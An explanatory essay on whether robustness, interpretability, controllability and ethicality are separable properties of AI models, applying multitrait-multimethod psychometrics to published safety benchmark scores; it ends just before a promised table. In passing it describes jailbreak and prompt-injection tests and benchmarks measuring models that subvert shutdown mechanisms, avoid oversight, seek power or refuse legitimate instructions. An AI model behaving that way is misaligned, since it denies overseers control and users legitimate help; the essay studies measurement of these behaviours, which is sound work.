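# Are robustness, interpretability, controllability and ethicality separate properties of AI models? The evidence from evaluation scores

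## The four properties and what it would mean for them to be separate

AI alignment research aims to make AI systems behave in line with human intentions and values. Because that aim is broad, researchers break it into parts. One well-known scheme has four: robustness, interpretability, controllability and ethicality (RICE). Ji, Qiu and colleagues proposed it in *AI Alignment* (2023), a long survey of the field that ACM Computing Surveys published in 2026. *AI Safety in Generative AI Large Language Models* (2024), a later survey of safety research, cites the four-part classification when it introduces alignment.

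The scheme lists four properties that a model should have, but doesn't specify whether models with one tend to have the others. Testers now publish scores relevant to several of the four, often for dozens of models at a time, so we can partly test this. If the scores rise and fall together, the four properties may be a single property. The scores may also move together for a less interesting reason, such as the models' general ability or the habits of whoever graded the answers.

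### The four objectives

Ji and colleagues define robustness as a system's resilience across diverse scenarios and under adversarial pressure. Their example is the jailbreak, a prompt written to get around a model's refusals. A chat model that refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent is robust in this respect if it also refuses when the user presents the request as a scene from a play.

Interpretability means that people can understand a system's inner reasoning. To achieve this, developers can make systems honest and open about their reasoning, or researchers can build tools that find concepts and mechanisms inside the neural network. For example, if a model rejects a loan application because of the applicant's postcode, it is interpretable in the first way if its written reasoning mentions the postcode, but not if it gives a plausible explanation about income instead.

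Controllability means that a system's actions and decisions stay subject to human oversight and intervention. It includes corrigibility, which means that the system does not resist shutdown or a change to its objectives. For example, a controllable software agent stops halfway through a job when its operator tells it to, rather than finishing the job first or disabling the stop command.

Ethicality is a commitment to human norms and values, both moral guidelines and other social norms. The survey's examples of failure include bias against particular groups and harm to individuals, and it also treats invasions of privacy as an ethical matter. *Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) tested 24 models on how well they protect people's privacy. Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored 5.00 out of 5 and Mistral Large 3 scored 1.22.

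Ji and colleagues offer the four properties, in no particular order, as "intermediate objectives in service of alignment". They write that these objectives and the field's research areas are "not in one-to-one correspondence", and they map which areas serve which objectives. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, primarily serves controllability and ethicality, and secondarily robustness. Red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, primarily serves robustness and ethicality. If one kind of training serves three objectives, models that have had more of it, or a better version of it, should score higher on all three, so the survey's mapping gives reason to expect some correlation between the scores.

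The definitions of the four properties overlap a little, and Ji and colleagues do not claim that the properties are statistically independent. If a jailbreak gets a model to help someone cause harm, the model has failed on robustness and, on most readings, on ethicality too. Interpretability matters partly because it lets people supervise a system, which is what controllability is about. *Strong and weak alignment of large language models with human values* (2024) links the properties more closely. It argues that an AI system with an internal model of what its actions cause could explain its reasoning, and that this internal model would also bear on controllability and, in part, on ethicality. Correlated scores would therefore not show that Ji and colleagues' survey is wrong. Whether a classification needs independent categories is a separate question.

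### Three meanings of "separate"

Someone who calls two properties separate may only mean that the words have different meanings, so that we can describe a model that has one property but not the other. The loan model that openly cites the postcode is an example, because its reasoning is visible but may still be discriminatory.

A stronger claim is that the properties vary independently across models, so knowing a model's score on one doesn't help predict its score on another. A different claim is that a developer can change one property of a given model without changing another.

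Two properties can differ in meaning without varying independently. Height and weight, for example, are different things, but taller people tend to be heavier. *Differences in the relationship of weight to height* (Johnson, Norris and colleagues, 2020) analysed measurements of 49,717 people from four British birth cohorts. A correlation of 0 means no linear relation and 1 means a perfect one. At age 42 or 43, the correlation between height and weight was 0.46 among men born in 1946, 0.44 among those born in 1958 and 0.39 among those born in 1970. Among women it was between 0.24 and 0.29.

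One property can also change without the other. Among the men born in 1946, average weight rose from 76.5 kilograms at age 36 to 85.4 in their early sixties, while average height stayed at about 175 centimetres. Height is less likely to change without weight, since a child who grows ten centimetres will almost certainly put on weight as well. Similarly, training might change an AI model's robustness without affecting its controllability, but it might not be possible to change controllability without affecting robustness.

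In that same group of men, the correlation between height and weight was 0.69 at age 11 but only 0.39 in their early sixties. Johnson and colleagues explain that puberty increases the spread of height and weight together, whereas fat, which varies a great deal between adults, has little to do with height. A correlation therefore depends on the group measured as well as on the two properties. For AI, the group is the model panel, the set of models in the comparison. A panel that mixes very small models with very large ones will show strong correlations among all the properties that improve with size.

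A correlation across models need not reflect what goes on inside each of them. *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2003) explains why with the example of a man called John, whose level of intelligence gives him a 70 percent chance of answering a test question correctly. This could mean that John himself would get it right seven times in ten, or that 70 percent of the people at his level always get it right and the other 30 percent never do. The test results would look the same in both cases. To tell which is true, one would have to ask John the question repeatedly and wipe his memory each time.

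Language models are easier to study than John. A tester can ask a thousand fresh copies the same question, and a developer can measure a copy before and after training it. Such training experiments provide direct evidence on whether one property can change alone, unlike a table of scores for many different models.

### Scores, correlations, factors and reliability

A model-level score is one number for one model on one test, usually an average over many questions. For instance, Petrova and Burden tested 24 models on 904 scenarios and had an LLM judge (a language model that grades other models' answers) score each result from 1 to 5. The models' overall averages ranged from 2.92 to 4.66. An average can obscure large differences between a model's scores. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, which had the highest overall average, scored 4.88 on safety and 4.03 on robustness.

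To correlate two scores, one first standardises each, so that 0 stands for the panel's average and 1 for one standard deviation above it. Each model then has two standardised values, z₁ and z₂, and the correlation r is the average of their products:

r = (1/n) Σ z₁z₂

Here n is the number of models. If the models that score above average on one test also do so on the other, most of the products are positive and r is high. The square of r is the share of the variance in one score that a straight-line prediction from the other score accounts for. For the men born in 1946, the correlation in middle age was 0.46, so height accounted for about a fifth of the variance in weight.

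Panels are small, so correlations between scores are less certain than published figures suggest. By the usual approximation, a correlation of 0.5 over 24 models is compatible with a true value from about 0.1 to 0.75. Even this range assumes that the models are unrelated, but models from the same developer tend to share data and training methods. Desai, Truong and colleagues allow for this in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) by resampling whole families of models when they estimate uncertainty.

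A latent factor is an unobserved variable that researchers infer from the correlations among several scores. General intelligence is the classic example. In the simplest version each standardised score is a multiple of the factor plus a remainder of its own:

scoreᵢ = λᵢF + eᵢ

F is the factor, λᵢ is the "loading" of test i on it, and eᵢ is the part specific to that test. Two tests should therefore correlate at the product of their loadings, so tests with loadings of 0.9 and 0.6 should correlate at 0.54. Among models with exactly the same F, the correlation should be zero. Researchers look for the smallest set of factors that reproduces the whole table of correlations reasonably well.

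A latent variable model that fits the scores does not prove that the factor exists, because, as Borsboom and colleagues point out, many different mechanisms can produce scores that fit. In a later article, *The concept of validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden argue that a test measures an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the results. A bathroom scale measures weight, even though its readings correlate with height. By the same reasoning, an ethics test whose scores correlate with general ability might still measure ethics, and to know whether it does, one has to find out what causes its scores to differ.

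Reliability is the share of the variance in a score that is not measurement error. It can differ sharply between tests that look alike. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) used two LLM judges from different developers to grade the same models. Their results correlated at 0.990 on over-refusal, the rejection of harmless requests, but the correlation for borderline answers on harmful compliance was 0.356.

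Unreliable scores make properties look more separate than they are. If the errors in two scores are unrelated, the observed correlation is the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. The judges' agreement can serve as a rough estimate of reliability. If two properties truly correlate at 0.8, scores with reliabilities of 0.99 and 0.36 would show a correlation of only about 0.48. Rönkkö and Cho (2022), in *An Updated Guideline for Assessing Discriminant Validity*, therefore base their test of whether two measures are distinct on the correlation corrected for measurement error.

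Errors on different tests can be related, though. If the same judge grades both a robustness test and an ethicality test and is lenient toward a certain style, models with that style score too high on both, and the measured correlation is too high.

### Five hypotheses

The first possibility is that the four names correspond to four latent factors, which may be moderately correlated, as height and weight are. If so, two robustness tests with different tasks and graders should correlate more strongly with each other than either does with a test of ethicality.

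Or there may be one general factor, so that a well-aligned model is better on all four properties. Petrova and Burden found something like this when they analysed the scores of 24 models on 37 behaviours. The first principal component, which is the weighted sum of the scores that captures the most variance, accounted for 60.2 percent of the variance, and the second for 7.8 percent. Their categories include robustness and corrigibility but not interpretability. They concede that the pattern could arise because developers apply similar training to all these behaviours. The sample of models is also small for an analysis of 37 variables.

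The general factor might simply measure capability. *Safetywashing* (2024) checks how closely safety benchmarks follow a capability component, which is the first principal component of models' scores on general ability benchmarks and explains around 70 percent of the variance in those scores. Petrova and Burden made a similar check on 19 of their models and found a correlation of 0.72 between their general factor and an index of capability. The two therefore share about half their variance, which is compatible with both hypotheses.

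A fourth explanation is the method, meaning the combination of task type, answer format and scorer. Desai and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that, in some cases, benchmarks with a similar design correlated more strongly than benchmarks meant to measure the same concept. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) isolates the effect of the scorer. Each of 13 open models answered each prompt once, and five scorers then graded the same answers, so any disagreement between scorers on a given set of prompts comes from the grading.

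Models may also differ on several real factors that cut across the four RICE properties. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) collected answers from 192 models on eight safety benchmarks. From the 134 models with complete scores, they extracted three factors: refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Together these explained 77 percent of the variance, while a single factor explained 47 percent and fitted badly. Strict models did well on tests of harmful requests and badly on a test that rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful. A strict model might therefore score higher on ethicality and on robustness to jailbreaks, but lower on controllability when it refuses a legitimate instruction. All three differences would come from one disposition that isn't among the four properties.

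These hypotheses can be partly true at the same time, and a single correlation between two tests is compatible with nearly all of them. To separate a property's effect on test scores from the effect of the measurement method, researchers need to measure several properties, each in several ways. The multitrait-multimethod matrix is based on this idea.

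## How a multitrait-multimethod matrix tests for separate properties

If one LLM judge grades two tests, some of the correlation between their scores may come from the judge, and adding more tests with the same judge will not show how much. Psychologists had the same problem with human raters. In 1920 Edward Thorndike thought it unreasonable that ratings of teachers' intelligence correlated at 0.63 with ratings of their voices. He suspected a halo effect, in which raters who think well of a person give high marks for everything, but he could use only common sense to judge what the correlation should have been.

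Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, proposed judging whether properties are separate by comparing correlations rather than by common sense. A researcher measures at least two properties (they call them traits), each by at least two methods, and puts all the correlations between the tests in one table. Some pairs of tests share only the property and others share only the method, so the researcher can compare their correlations to see which affects the scores more.

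### The parts of the matrix

Measuring four properties with the same three methods would give 12 tests and 66 correlations between them. Twelve would be convergent correlations, which are between tests of the same property by different methods. Another 18 would be between tests of different properties by the same method, such as multiple-choice robustness and multiple-choice ethicality. The other 36 would be between tests that share neither property nor method. Campbell and Fiske put each test's reliability on the diagonal, where an ordinary correlation table has ones.

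Campbell and Fiske treat reliability and convergence as regions on one continuum. Reliability is agreement between two measurements of the same property made in nearly the same way, and convergence is agreement between two made in very different ways. If a tester runs the same jailbreak test twice on a model and gets the same score, that is evidence of reliability. Swapping one LLM judge for another changes the method slightly more, though both judges still read the same answers. Agreement between a multiple-choice quiz about jailbreaks and a week of attacks by human red-teamers would be much better evidence that both measure robustness.

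### The four criteria and what failure means

Campbell and Fiske first require the convergent correlations to be clearly above zero and large enough to be worth pursuing. If two tests of the same property, such as robustness, don't correlate, Campbell and Fiske suggest three possible explanations: neither method is adequate, one of them measures something else, or the property is not a single thing. For instance, a model that resists jailbreaks might cope badly with misspelled questions, in which case "robustness" would cover two unrelated abilities.

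A convergent correlation should also be higher than the correlations between tests that share neither property nor method. Campbell and Fiske found that published tests often failed this requirement. One example was a test of social intelligence that Robert Thorndike examined in 1936. Its subtests on remembering names and faces, sense of humour and recognising mental states correlated with one another at 0.23 to 0.31, but with dissimilar subtests of general mental alertness at 0.29 to 0.40. The data therefore gave no reason to think of social intelligence as a separate ability. Similarly, if an ethicality benchmark correlated better with a differently designed robustness benchmark than with other measures of ethicality, its scores would give no reason to think of ethicality as a separate property.

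The next requirement, which is harder to meet, is that two tests of one property by different methods should correlate more strongly than tests of different properties by the same method. In a 1934 study of schoolchildren, classmates' ratings of courtesy, honesty, poise and school drive correlated with one another at 0.63 to 0.78, but a word-association test of the same four traits correlated with the matching ratings at only 0.10 to 0.16. The ratings may mostly have reflected how much the class liked each child, so on their own they could mislead someone into concluding that courteous children are also honest, poised and hard-working. When tests fail this requirement, the properties could still be distinct, but method variance is too large for the scores to be good evidence of whether they are.

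Finally, the properties should be related in the same way whichever method is used. If ethicality correlates more strongly with controllability than with robustness on multiple-choice tests, it should do so on judged tests too. Otherwise, claims about how the properties are related hold for only one kind of test. *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby* (Marsh, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple index for this, calculated by listing the correlations among the properties under each method and then correlating the lists. Four properties give six correlations per list, but two give only one, which leaves no pattern to compare.

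Meeting all four criteria shows only that the traits in the matrix are distinguishable from each other. If a matrix of robustness and ethicality includes no capability test, both might still be indistinguishable from general capability. Campbell and Fiske point out that no one can show a trait to be different from all other traits, and they recommend including at least two traits that the researcher expects to be unrelated.

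The methods also need to be very different from each other. Campbell and Fiske warn against measuring two traits by questionnaire and a third by observing behaviour. The first two may correlate only because both were measured by questionnaire, which would make the third look separate. The same thing could happen with RICE if LLM judges graded robustness, controllability and ethicality, while interpretability scores came from experiments on the model's internal activations. Interpretability might then look separate even if it were closely related to the other three.

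Researchers partly choose what counts as a method. Campbell and Fiske rearranged the social intelligence data so that memory, comprehension and vocabulary became the traits, and social or abstract content became the method. Comprehension and vocabulary then showed some validity, with convergent correlations of 0.48 and 0.47. Similarly, a researcher measuring ethical judgement could treat a model's readiness to refuse as part of the method, while one studying refusal could treat it as the trait.

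### An invented example

Suppose a tester measures robustness and ethicality by two methods. In the multiple-choice tests, a model picks the safest of four replies to a jailbreak, or the least harmful of four actions. In the free-response tests, it writes a reply to a jailbreak or advice on a dilemma, and an LLM judge scores the text. The numbers below are invented, and those in brackets are reliabilities.

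| | Robustness, multiple choice | Ethicality, multiple choice | Robustness, judged | Ethicality, judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness, multiple choice | (0.90) | | | |
| Ethicality, multiple choice | 0.60 | (0.90) | | |
| Robustness, judged | 0.55 | 0.35 | (0.90) | |
| Ethicality, judged | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.65 | (0.90) |

The convergent correlations are respectable, at 0.55 for robustness and 0.50 for ethicality. Both are higher than the correlations between tests that differ in both property and method, which are 0.30 and 0.35, so the two properties look distinct so far.

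But the multiple-choice tests of robustness and ethicality correlate at 0.60, and the judged tests at 0.65. Both correlations are higher than either convergent correlation, so the scores fail the same-method criterion. A model's judged ethicality score predicts its judged robustness score better than its multiple-choice robustness score does.

Correlations between different properties average 0.625 when both are measured with the same method and 0.325 when the methods differ. The gap shows the amount of method variance. A tester who used only the judge would have seen a single correlation of 0.65 and might have reported that robust models tend to be ethical. The correlation is about half as large when the two properties are measured with different methods.

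These numbers are realistic. Campbell and Fiske reprint a matrix for knowledge of mechanical and electrical facts, tested with verbal or pictorial questions. The convergent correlations were 0.61 and 0.51, the same-method correlations were 0.63 and 0.64, and the correlations between tests that differed in both subject and question form were 0.49 and 0.45. The psychologist Philip Vernon estimated that a general factor accounted for 61 percent of the systematic variance, the form of the questions for a little over 21 percent, and the subject matter for a little over 11 percent.

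Campbell and Fiske say the general factor in those data can't be interpreted. People with workshop experience may have known more about both subjects, but both tests were multiple choice, so the factor could also reflect motivation or test-taking skill. Campbell and Fiske thought only more varied methods and less closely related traits could show which explanation was right. A general factor in safety scores is ambiguous in the same way when every test requires the model to follow complicated written instructions.

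### The heterotrait-monotrait ratio

Comparing correlations one at a time becomes tedious in a large matrix, and a few will be out of order by chance. The heterotrait-monotrait ratio reduces the comparison to one number for each pair of properties. It divides the average correlation between measures of different properties by the typical correlation between measures of the same one:

ratio = r̄(AB) / √(r̄(A) × r̄(B))

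Here r̄(AB) is the average correlation between measures of property A and measures of property B, r̄(A) is the average among measures of A, and r̄(B) is the average among measures of B. A ratio near 1 means that tests of different properties correlate about as strongly as tests of the same property, so the scores don't support treating A and B as separate properties.

In the invented matrix, the bottom of the fraction is √(0.55 × 0.50), or 0.524. The four cross-property correlations average 0.475, which gives a ratio of 0.91. If we use only the pairs with different methods, the average is 0.325 and the ratio falls to 0.62. *HTMT2* (Roemer, Schuberth and Henseler, 2021) reports that researchers usually treat a ratio above 0.85 as a problem if they are strict, or above 0.90 if they are lenient. Robustness and ethicality therefore fail both thresholds on the first calculation and easily pass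 both on the second. The difference comes entirely from whether we count pairs of tests that share a method. For the mechanical and electrical facts, the ratio is 0.99 with those pairs and 0.84 without them.

The second version is closer to Campbell and Fiske's reasoning, but researchers don't usually calculate it. In most studies, they use a single questionnaire and treat each question as if it were a separate method, so any habit that affects all the answers also affects the ratio. Rönkkö and Cho therefore object to the ratio's name, which they argue wrongly suggests a multimethod test. They prove that the ratio is an old statistic, a correlation corrected for unreliability.

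The ratio also assumes that all measures of a property reflect it equally well. Roemer and colleagues relax this assumption by replacing the arithmetic averages with geometric ones. In the invented example, this lowers the ratio over all pairs from 0.91 to 0.86 and leaves the different-method version at 0.62. The geometric version requires every correlation to be positive. In the original formula, negative correlations cancel positive ones and make the result untrustworthy. Safety tests can produce negative correlations because models that refuse a lot tend to do well on tests of harmful requests and badly on tests of harmless ones.

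The thresholds have no good derivation. Pieters, Baumgartner and Pieters (2025), in *Improving the Discriminant Validation of Multi-Item Scales*, list proposals from 0.70 to 0.95 for the highest acceptable correlation between two constructs. They point out that simulations can't settle which is right. One well-known simulation supported 0.85, but it had assumed from the start that a true correlation of 0.75 was acceptable and one of 0.90 was not. Rönkkö and Cho prefer bands. A correlation below 0.80 is no problem, one from 0.80 to 0.90 is a marginal problem, one above 0.90 is a moderate problem, and the problem is severe if the data can't rule out a correlation of 1. The bands are also a convention, but they put 0.84 and 0.86 in the same category, whereas a single cutoff of 0.85 would make them opposite findings.

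### Correcting for unreliable scores

In 1904 Charles Spearman published a correction that reverses the shrinking effect of unreliable scores:

corrected r = observed r / √(reliability₁ × reliability₂)

If two tests correlate at 0.50 and have reliabilities of 0.60 and 0.70, the correlation corrected for unreliability is 0.50 / √0.42, or 0.77. At 0.50 the two properties seem fairly distinct, but 0.77 is close to Rönkkö and Cho's marginal band.

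All four tests in the invented matrix have a reliability of 0.90, so the correction divides every correlation by 0.90 and leaves their order unchanged. If the reliabilities differed, the correction could change the order. A noisy test of ethicality will agree poorly with a good one, and Campbell and Fiske warn that this can make the good test seem to have more method variance than it does.

The correction can also produce an impossible correlation, one above 1. If the reliabilities in the earlier example were 0.36 and 0.60, the observed correlation of 0.50 would become 1.08 after correction. Rönkkö and Cho explain that the formula assumes the errors in the two tests are unrelated to each other and to the properties. A shared judge breaks this assumption. Suppose two tests graded by one judge correlate at 0.65 and have reliabilities of 0.60 and 0.70. The corrected correlation is 1.00, as if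 the tests measured the same thing, although some of the 0.65 may come from the judge's taste in prose. Spearman's formula corrects only for random error. Pieters and colleagues note that random error nearly always lowers a correlation, whereas systematic error can raise or lower it.

The corrected correlation also depends on which reliability goes into the formula. Repeated runs of a test might agree almost perfectly while two judges disagree about the same answers. The correction will then be almost zero if it uses the agreement between runs, but may be very large if it uses the agreement between judges. A corrected correlation is therefore hard to interpret unless its author says which errors the reliability covers.

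### Models with property factors and method factors

Confirmatory factor analysis goes further and tries to estimate the contributions of property and method separately. The researcher specifies in advance which factors affect which tests, and then checks how well the model reproduces the correlations. For a test of property p by method m, the score is

score = λPₚ + γMₘ + e

where Pₚ is the property factor, Mₘ is the method factor, λ and γ are the test's loadings on them, and e is error. In the fullest version, the property factors may correlate with each other and so may the method factors. The correlation between the property factors is the number we want, since it leaves out both random error and the effects of a shared method.

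The data often can't determine the correlation between two properties. Two properties measured by two methods give ten observed quantities (four variances and six covariances), but the full model has 14 unknowns (eight loadings, four error variances and two correlations between factors). Even if we assume the loadings are equal across tests, very different answers fit equally well. In the invented example, the averages in the table imply a correlation of 0.62 between robustness and ethicality if the two method factors are unrelated, but 0.11 if the method factors correlate at 0.50.

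Three properties and three methods give 45 observed quantities for 33 unknowns, which is enough information in principle. But Marsh and colleagues report that, in practice, the software often fails to reach a solution for the full model or returns a negative variance, which is impossible. This happens even with data simulated from that same model. It may be because, as in the invented example, variance can move between the property factors and the method factors with little effect on the fit, so small sampling errors can push an estimate outside its possible range.

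Researchers avoid this problem by simplifying the model. They may assume that the methods are uncorrelated, leave out one method factor, or replace the method factors with correlated errors. These versions are more stable, but each restricts how methods can affect the scores. In the invented example, assuming uncorrelated methods amounts to choosing 0.62. Marsh and colleagues say that even experts don't agree on which version is best.

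Their own proposal drops the method factors. They estimate one latent factor for each combination of property and method, using several questions for each, and then test Campbell and Fiske's criteria on the correlations between those factors, corrected for measurement error. They demonstrate this approach on data from 18,047 students in four countries. Many AI benchmarks have enough questions for it, but there are far fewer independent models than students in that sample.

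### How much a small panel can show

With 18 models, an observed correlation of 0.50 has a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.04 to 0.78, so the true correlation could be negligible or high enough to cast doubt on whether the properties are separate. A researcher needs about 85 independent models to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.30 at the usual 5 percent significance level.

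Campbell and Fiske's criteria are even more demanding, because they compare correlations with one another. In the invented example, the convergent correlation for robustness is 0.55, and the correlation between multiple-choice robustness and judged ethicality is 0.30. With 18 models, a standard test for two correlations that share a variable gives a p-value of about 0.19, so the difference could easily be chance. Detecting it with 80 percent probability would take about 70 models. The same-method criterion compares 0.55 with 0.60, and detecting that difference with the same probability would take more than 2,000 models.

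Asking more questions or repeating runs makes each model's score more reliable but doesn't increase the number of models in the sample. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) gave 25 models from 17 developers 300 statements about their own behaviour, 30 times each, producing about 225,000 responses. Contreras weighted the repeated runs so that the sample size in the factor analysis stayed at 25. The correlation between how verbose models say they are and how verbose people find them was 0.40, with an interval from −0.18 to 0.70. A confirmatory model of the questionnaire also fitted badly, scoring 0.528 on an index where researchers commonly look for at least 0.90.

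The choice of models matters as well as their number. If every model refuses nearly all the harmful requests in a test, scores on that test hardly vary and will correlate weakly with scores on other tests. Campbell and Fiske consider it especially misleading when scores span a narrow range for some traits and a wide range for others. Suppose recent models all score between 95 and 100 percent on a jailbreak test but between 30 and 90 percent on a controllability test. Robustness might then look unrelated to the other properties only because the jailbreak test had become too easy.

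Models from one family are not independent observations, because they share data and training methods. If their developer cares about both jailbreaks and bias, all of them will score well on both, and the panel will seem to contain several pieces of evidence for a correlation when they all result from one developer's decision.

Suppose 18 models come from six families of three, and family membership accounts for 80 percent of the variance in each score. By a standard approximation, the 18 models then provide about as much information about a correlation as eight independent models would. The confidence interval around a correlation of 0.50 widens to roughly −0.3 to 0.9.

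Resampling by family accounts for this. The researcher draws families at random from the panel, with replacement, until the sample has as many families as the panel. The sample includes every model in each drawn family, and a family drawn twice counts twice. The researcher then recalculates the correlation and repeats the process thousands of times. The middle 95 percent of the results form the confidence interval. Desai and colleagues, whose 53 models belong to 31 families, used this method, with 5,000 repetitions when they tested whether individual benchmarks had the right label.

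The method gives unreliable intervals when there are few families. Six families, for example, allow only 462 different resamples. The boundaries between families can also be unclear, because some developers build on another company's open-weight model or train on its outputs.

A simpler check is to leave out one model family at a time. When Contreras did this, most of the questionnaire's structure remained, but the verbosity factor changed substantially without OpenAI's four models. Its similarity to the original factor fell to 0.611, below the 0.95 that would indicate equivalence. A correlation between safety properties could also depend on one developer's models, and a single figure for the whole panel would not show this.

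### Earlier uses on language models

In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) applied parts of this approach to the "personality" of language models. They gave 18 models two questionnaires that measure the same five traits, and varied the prompt in 1,250 ways, mainly by asking the model to answer as different people. They then calculated the convergent and discriminant correlations separately for each model. A high convergent correlation for extraversion therefore means that the characters a model plays as more extraverted on one questionnaire also tend to be more extraverted on the other. Because each correlation comes from a single model, it doesn't show whether more extraverted models are also more agreeable, which would be the equivalent of the question about RICE.

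Contreras compared models using three methods: the models' descriptions of themselves, ratings by 151 people and ratings by LLM judges. The self-descriptions were very reliable, with internal consistency of at least 0.93 on all five factors. But they correlated with the human ratings at only 0.09 on average, while the human ratings and the LLM judges' ratings correlated at 0.51. On a factor for how responsive and engaging a model is, the self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with the LLM judges' ratings and at 0.18 with the human ratings. Two methods that both rely on language models may therefore share method variance, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it appears.

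Researchers have tried to bring the full design to AI evaluation. The conceptual framework in *Coordinates of Capability* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026), for example, divides a measured effect into trait, method and error. This is hard in practice because nobody built the existing benchmarks to fill a matrix. Desai and colleagues point out that benchmarks don't vary systematically by method and that their creators often leave the concept being measured vague. A robustness test and an ethicality test may differ in task, answer format and scorer all at once, so a researcher who wants a matrix for the RICE properties has to assemble it from whatever combinations exist.

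## Which published scores can stand for each property

A matrix for the four properties needs scores for the same models on every test. These are easiest to find in a benchmark suite, a collection of tests that one team runs on one set of models. Single benchmarks can fill cells that the suites leave empty, but their scores are harder to combine because each benchmark has its own list of models.

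### The suites

Percy Liang and colleagues at Stanford University set the pattern for broad evaluations in 2022 with HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models). According to *Can We Trust AI Agents?* (2024), they scored 30 models on accuracy, calibration, robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. The scores for each model are public. Fairness, bias and toxicity fall under ethicality, so HELM covers two of the four properties, robustness and ethicality. It has no score for controllability, and none for interpretability unless one counts calibration, the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right.

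*DecodingTrust* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) scored GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and six open models with about 7 billion parameters on eight "perspectives", and reported results down to the sub-tests. Three perspectives concern robustness to text that an attacker has altered, to unfamiliar styles and topics, and to misleading examples in the prompt. The other five (toxicity, stereotype bias, privacy, machine ethics and fairness) fit under ethicality. Oddly, four of the small models have a perfect 100 for fairness, while GPT-4 has 63.67. Wang and colleagues warn that a high fairness score can go with poor predictions. For example, a model that predicts the same income for everybody treats men and women alike.

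*TrustLLM*, released in 2024, covers 16 models and more than 30 datasets. Its six dimensions are truthfulness, safety, fairness, robustness, privacy and machine ethics, so it too covers robustness and ethicality. Its principles also include transparency and accountability, which are the closest to interpretability and controllability, but these were too difficult to benchmark, according to the project's website, *A Comprehensive Study of Trustworthiness in Large Language Models*. The site has a public rank card for the six dimensions.

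In *COMPL-AI Framework*, Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues (2024) translated the six ethical principles of the European Union's AI Act into technical requirements, ran up to 23 benchmarks on 12 models and published the scores. The benchmarks cover robustness and ethicality well, but for human agency and oversight they found no requirement that applies to a model on its own. They list corrigibility as a requirement but give it no score, because it has no clear technical definition and no benchmark.

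COMPL-AI is the only one of these suites that gives each model a score called "interpretability", and that score measures calibration. Models answer trivia questions and assess their own answers, and Guldimann and colleagues check whether these assessments match the models' accuracy. They also check this for the probabilities that models assign to multiple-choice answers. They concede that this misses some aspects of interpretability. A well-calibrated model could still give no sign that it rejected a loan application because of the postcode. Explainability is a separate requirement in their scheme, and they leave it unscored for lack of adequate tools.

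TrustLLM's successor, TrustGen, generates new test cases so that models are less likely to have seen them in training. Huang, Gao and colleagues (2025) used it in *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* to score 19 language models on TrustLLM's six dimensions and on "advanced AI risk". That last score is the closest to controllability, although the label could also cover risks that have little to do with human oversight. The scores are public, but the fairness and privacy figures are identical to two decimal places for 16 of the 19 models. This looks like a copying error, which would inflate the correlation between the two.

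The models in all these suites are now old, and even TrustGen's newest date from around the end of 2024, but some of the tests are still in use. *Benchmarking Trustworthiness of SLMs* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses four of TrustLLM's dimensions to compare small language models with compressed versions of larger ones. It reports 46 sets of scores, but these come from only 11 base models.

Many testers now test agents, which are models that use tools and act over several steps. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 40 agent-safety benchmarks, only two of them from 2023. Most focus on one or two kinds of risk. Among recent studies that score many models on many behaviours, Petrova and Burden's comes closest to covering the four properties, lacking only interpretability. But an LLM judge produced all of its scores,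 so the study measures each property by only one method.

### What fills each cell

Several kinds of test measure robustness. AdvGLUE measures a model's accuracy on ordinary language tasks, such as deciding whether a review is positive, using text that attackers have changed to cause mistakes. Guldimann and colleagues also measure how much a model's performance on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, changes when the questions contain spelling errors, dialect or paraphrases. In jailbreak tests, the model writes a free response to a harmful request, and a grader decides whether it complied.

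For agents, AgentDojo has 97 tasks in settings such as email and banking, and 629 security tests in which the data the agent reads contains an attacker's instructions. A program then checks the environment to determine whether the attack worked and whether the agent finished the user's task. InjecAgent has 1,054 similar attack cases and records whether the agent called the attacker's tool.

The suites have no multiple-choice test of controllability. LLM RuLES, part of COMPL-AI, gives a model rules in 14 scenarios, and a program checks whether the model breaks them when a user tries to make it. Petrova and Burden instead use their LLM judge to score corrigibility scenarios. Among the agent benchmarks, Shutdown Resistance measures how often a model subverts a mechanism meant to shut it down, over more than 100,000 trials with 13 models. AgentMisalignment has nine evaluations of behaviours such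 as avoiding oversight and seeking power. ST-WebAgentBench pairs 375 web tasks with policies, such as getting the user's consent, and its main score counts a task as complete only if the agent followed the policies.

Ethicality has the most tests. In ETHICS a model judges whether a described act is morally wrong, and in MoralChoice it chooses between two actions. BBQ measures how often a model gives a prejudiced answer to a question that the context leaves unanswerable.

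*Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (Contreras, 2025) used free responses instead. The models answered 250 prompts written to provoke violations of ten policies, on subjects such as hate speech and self-harm, and an LLM judge passed or failed each answer. The average pass rate was 95.7 percent for misinformation but 24.3 percent for privacy and impersonation. A single score for ethicality therefore depends heavily on the mix of subjects tested.

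Three agent benchmarks also bear on ethicality. MACHIAVELLI has 134 text-based games in which a player can gain by behaving badly, and it uses labels on each scene to measure how often the model does so. ODCV-Bench puts an agent under pressure to meet a performance target in 40 professional scenarios, and an LLM judge decides whether the agent broke ethical, legal or safety constraints to meet it. AgentHarm has 110 basic tasks that are openly harmful, such as fraud, and graders follow a human-written rubric for each one.

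In the table, a dagger marks tests that could also count toward another of the four properties. "None" means that no suite or benchmark above fills the cell.

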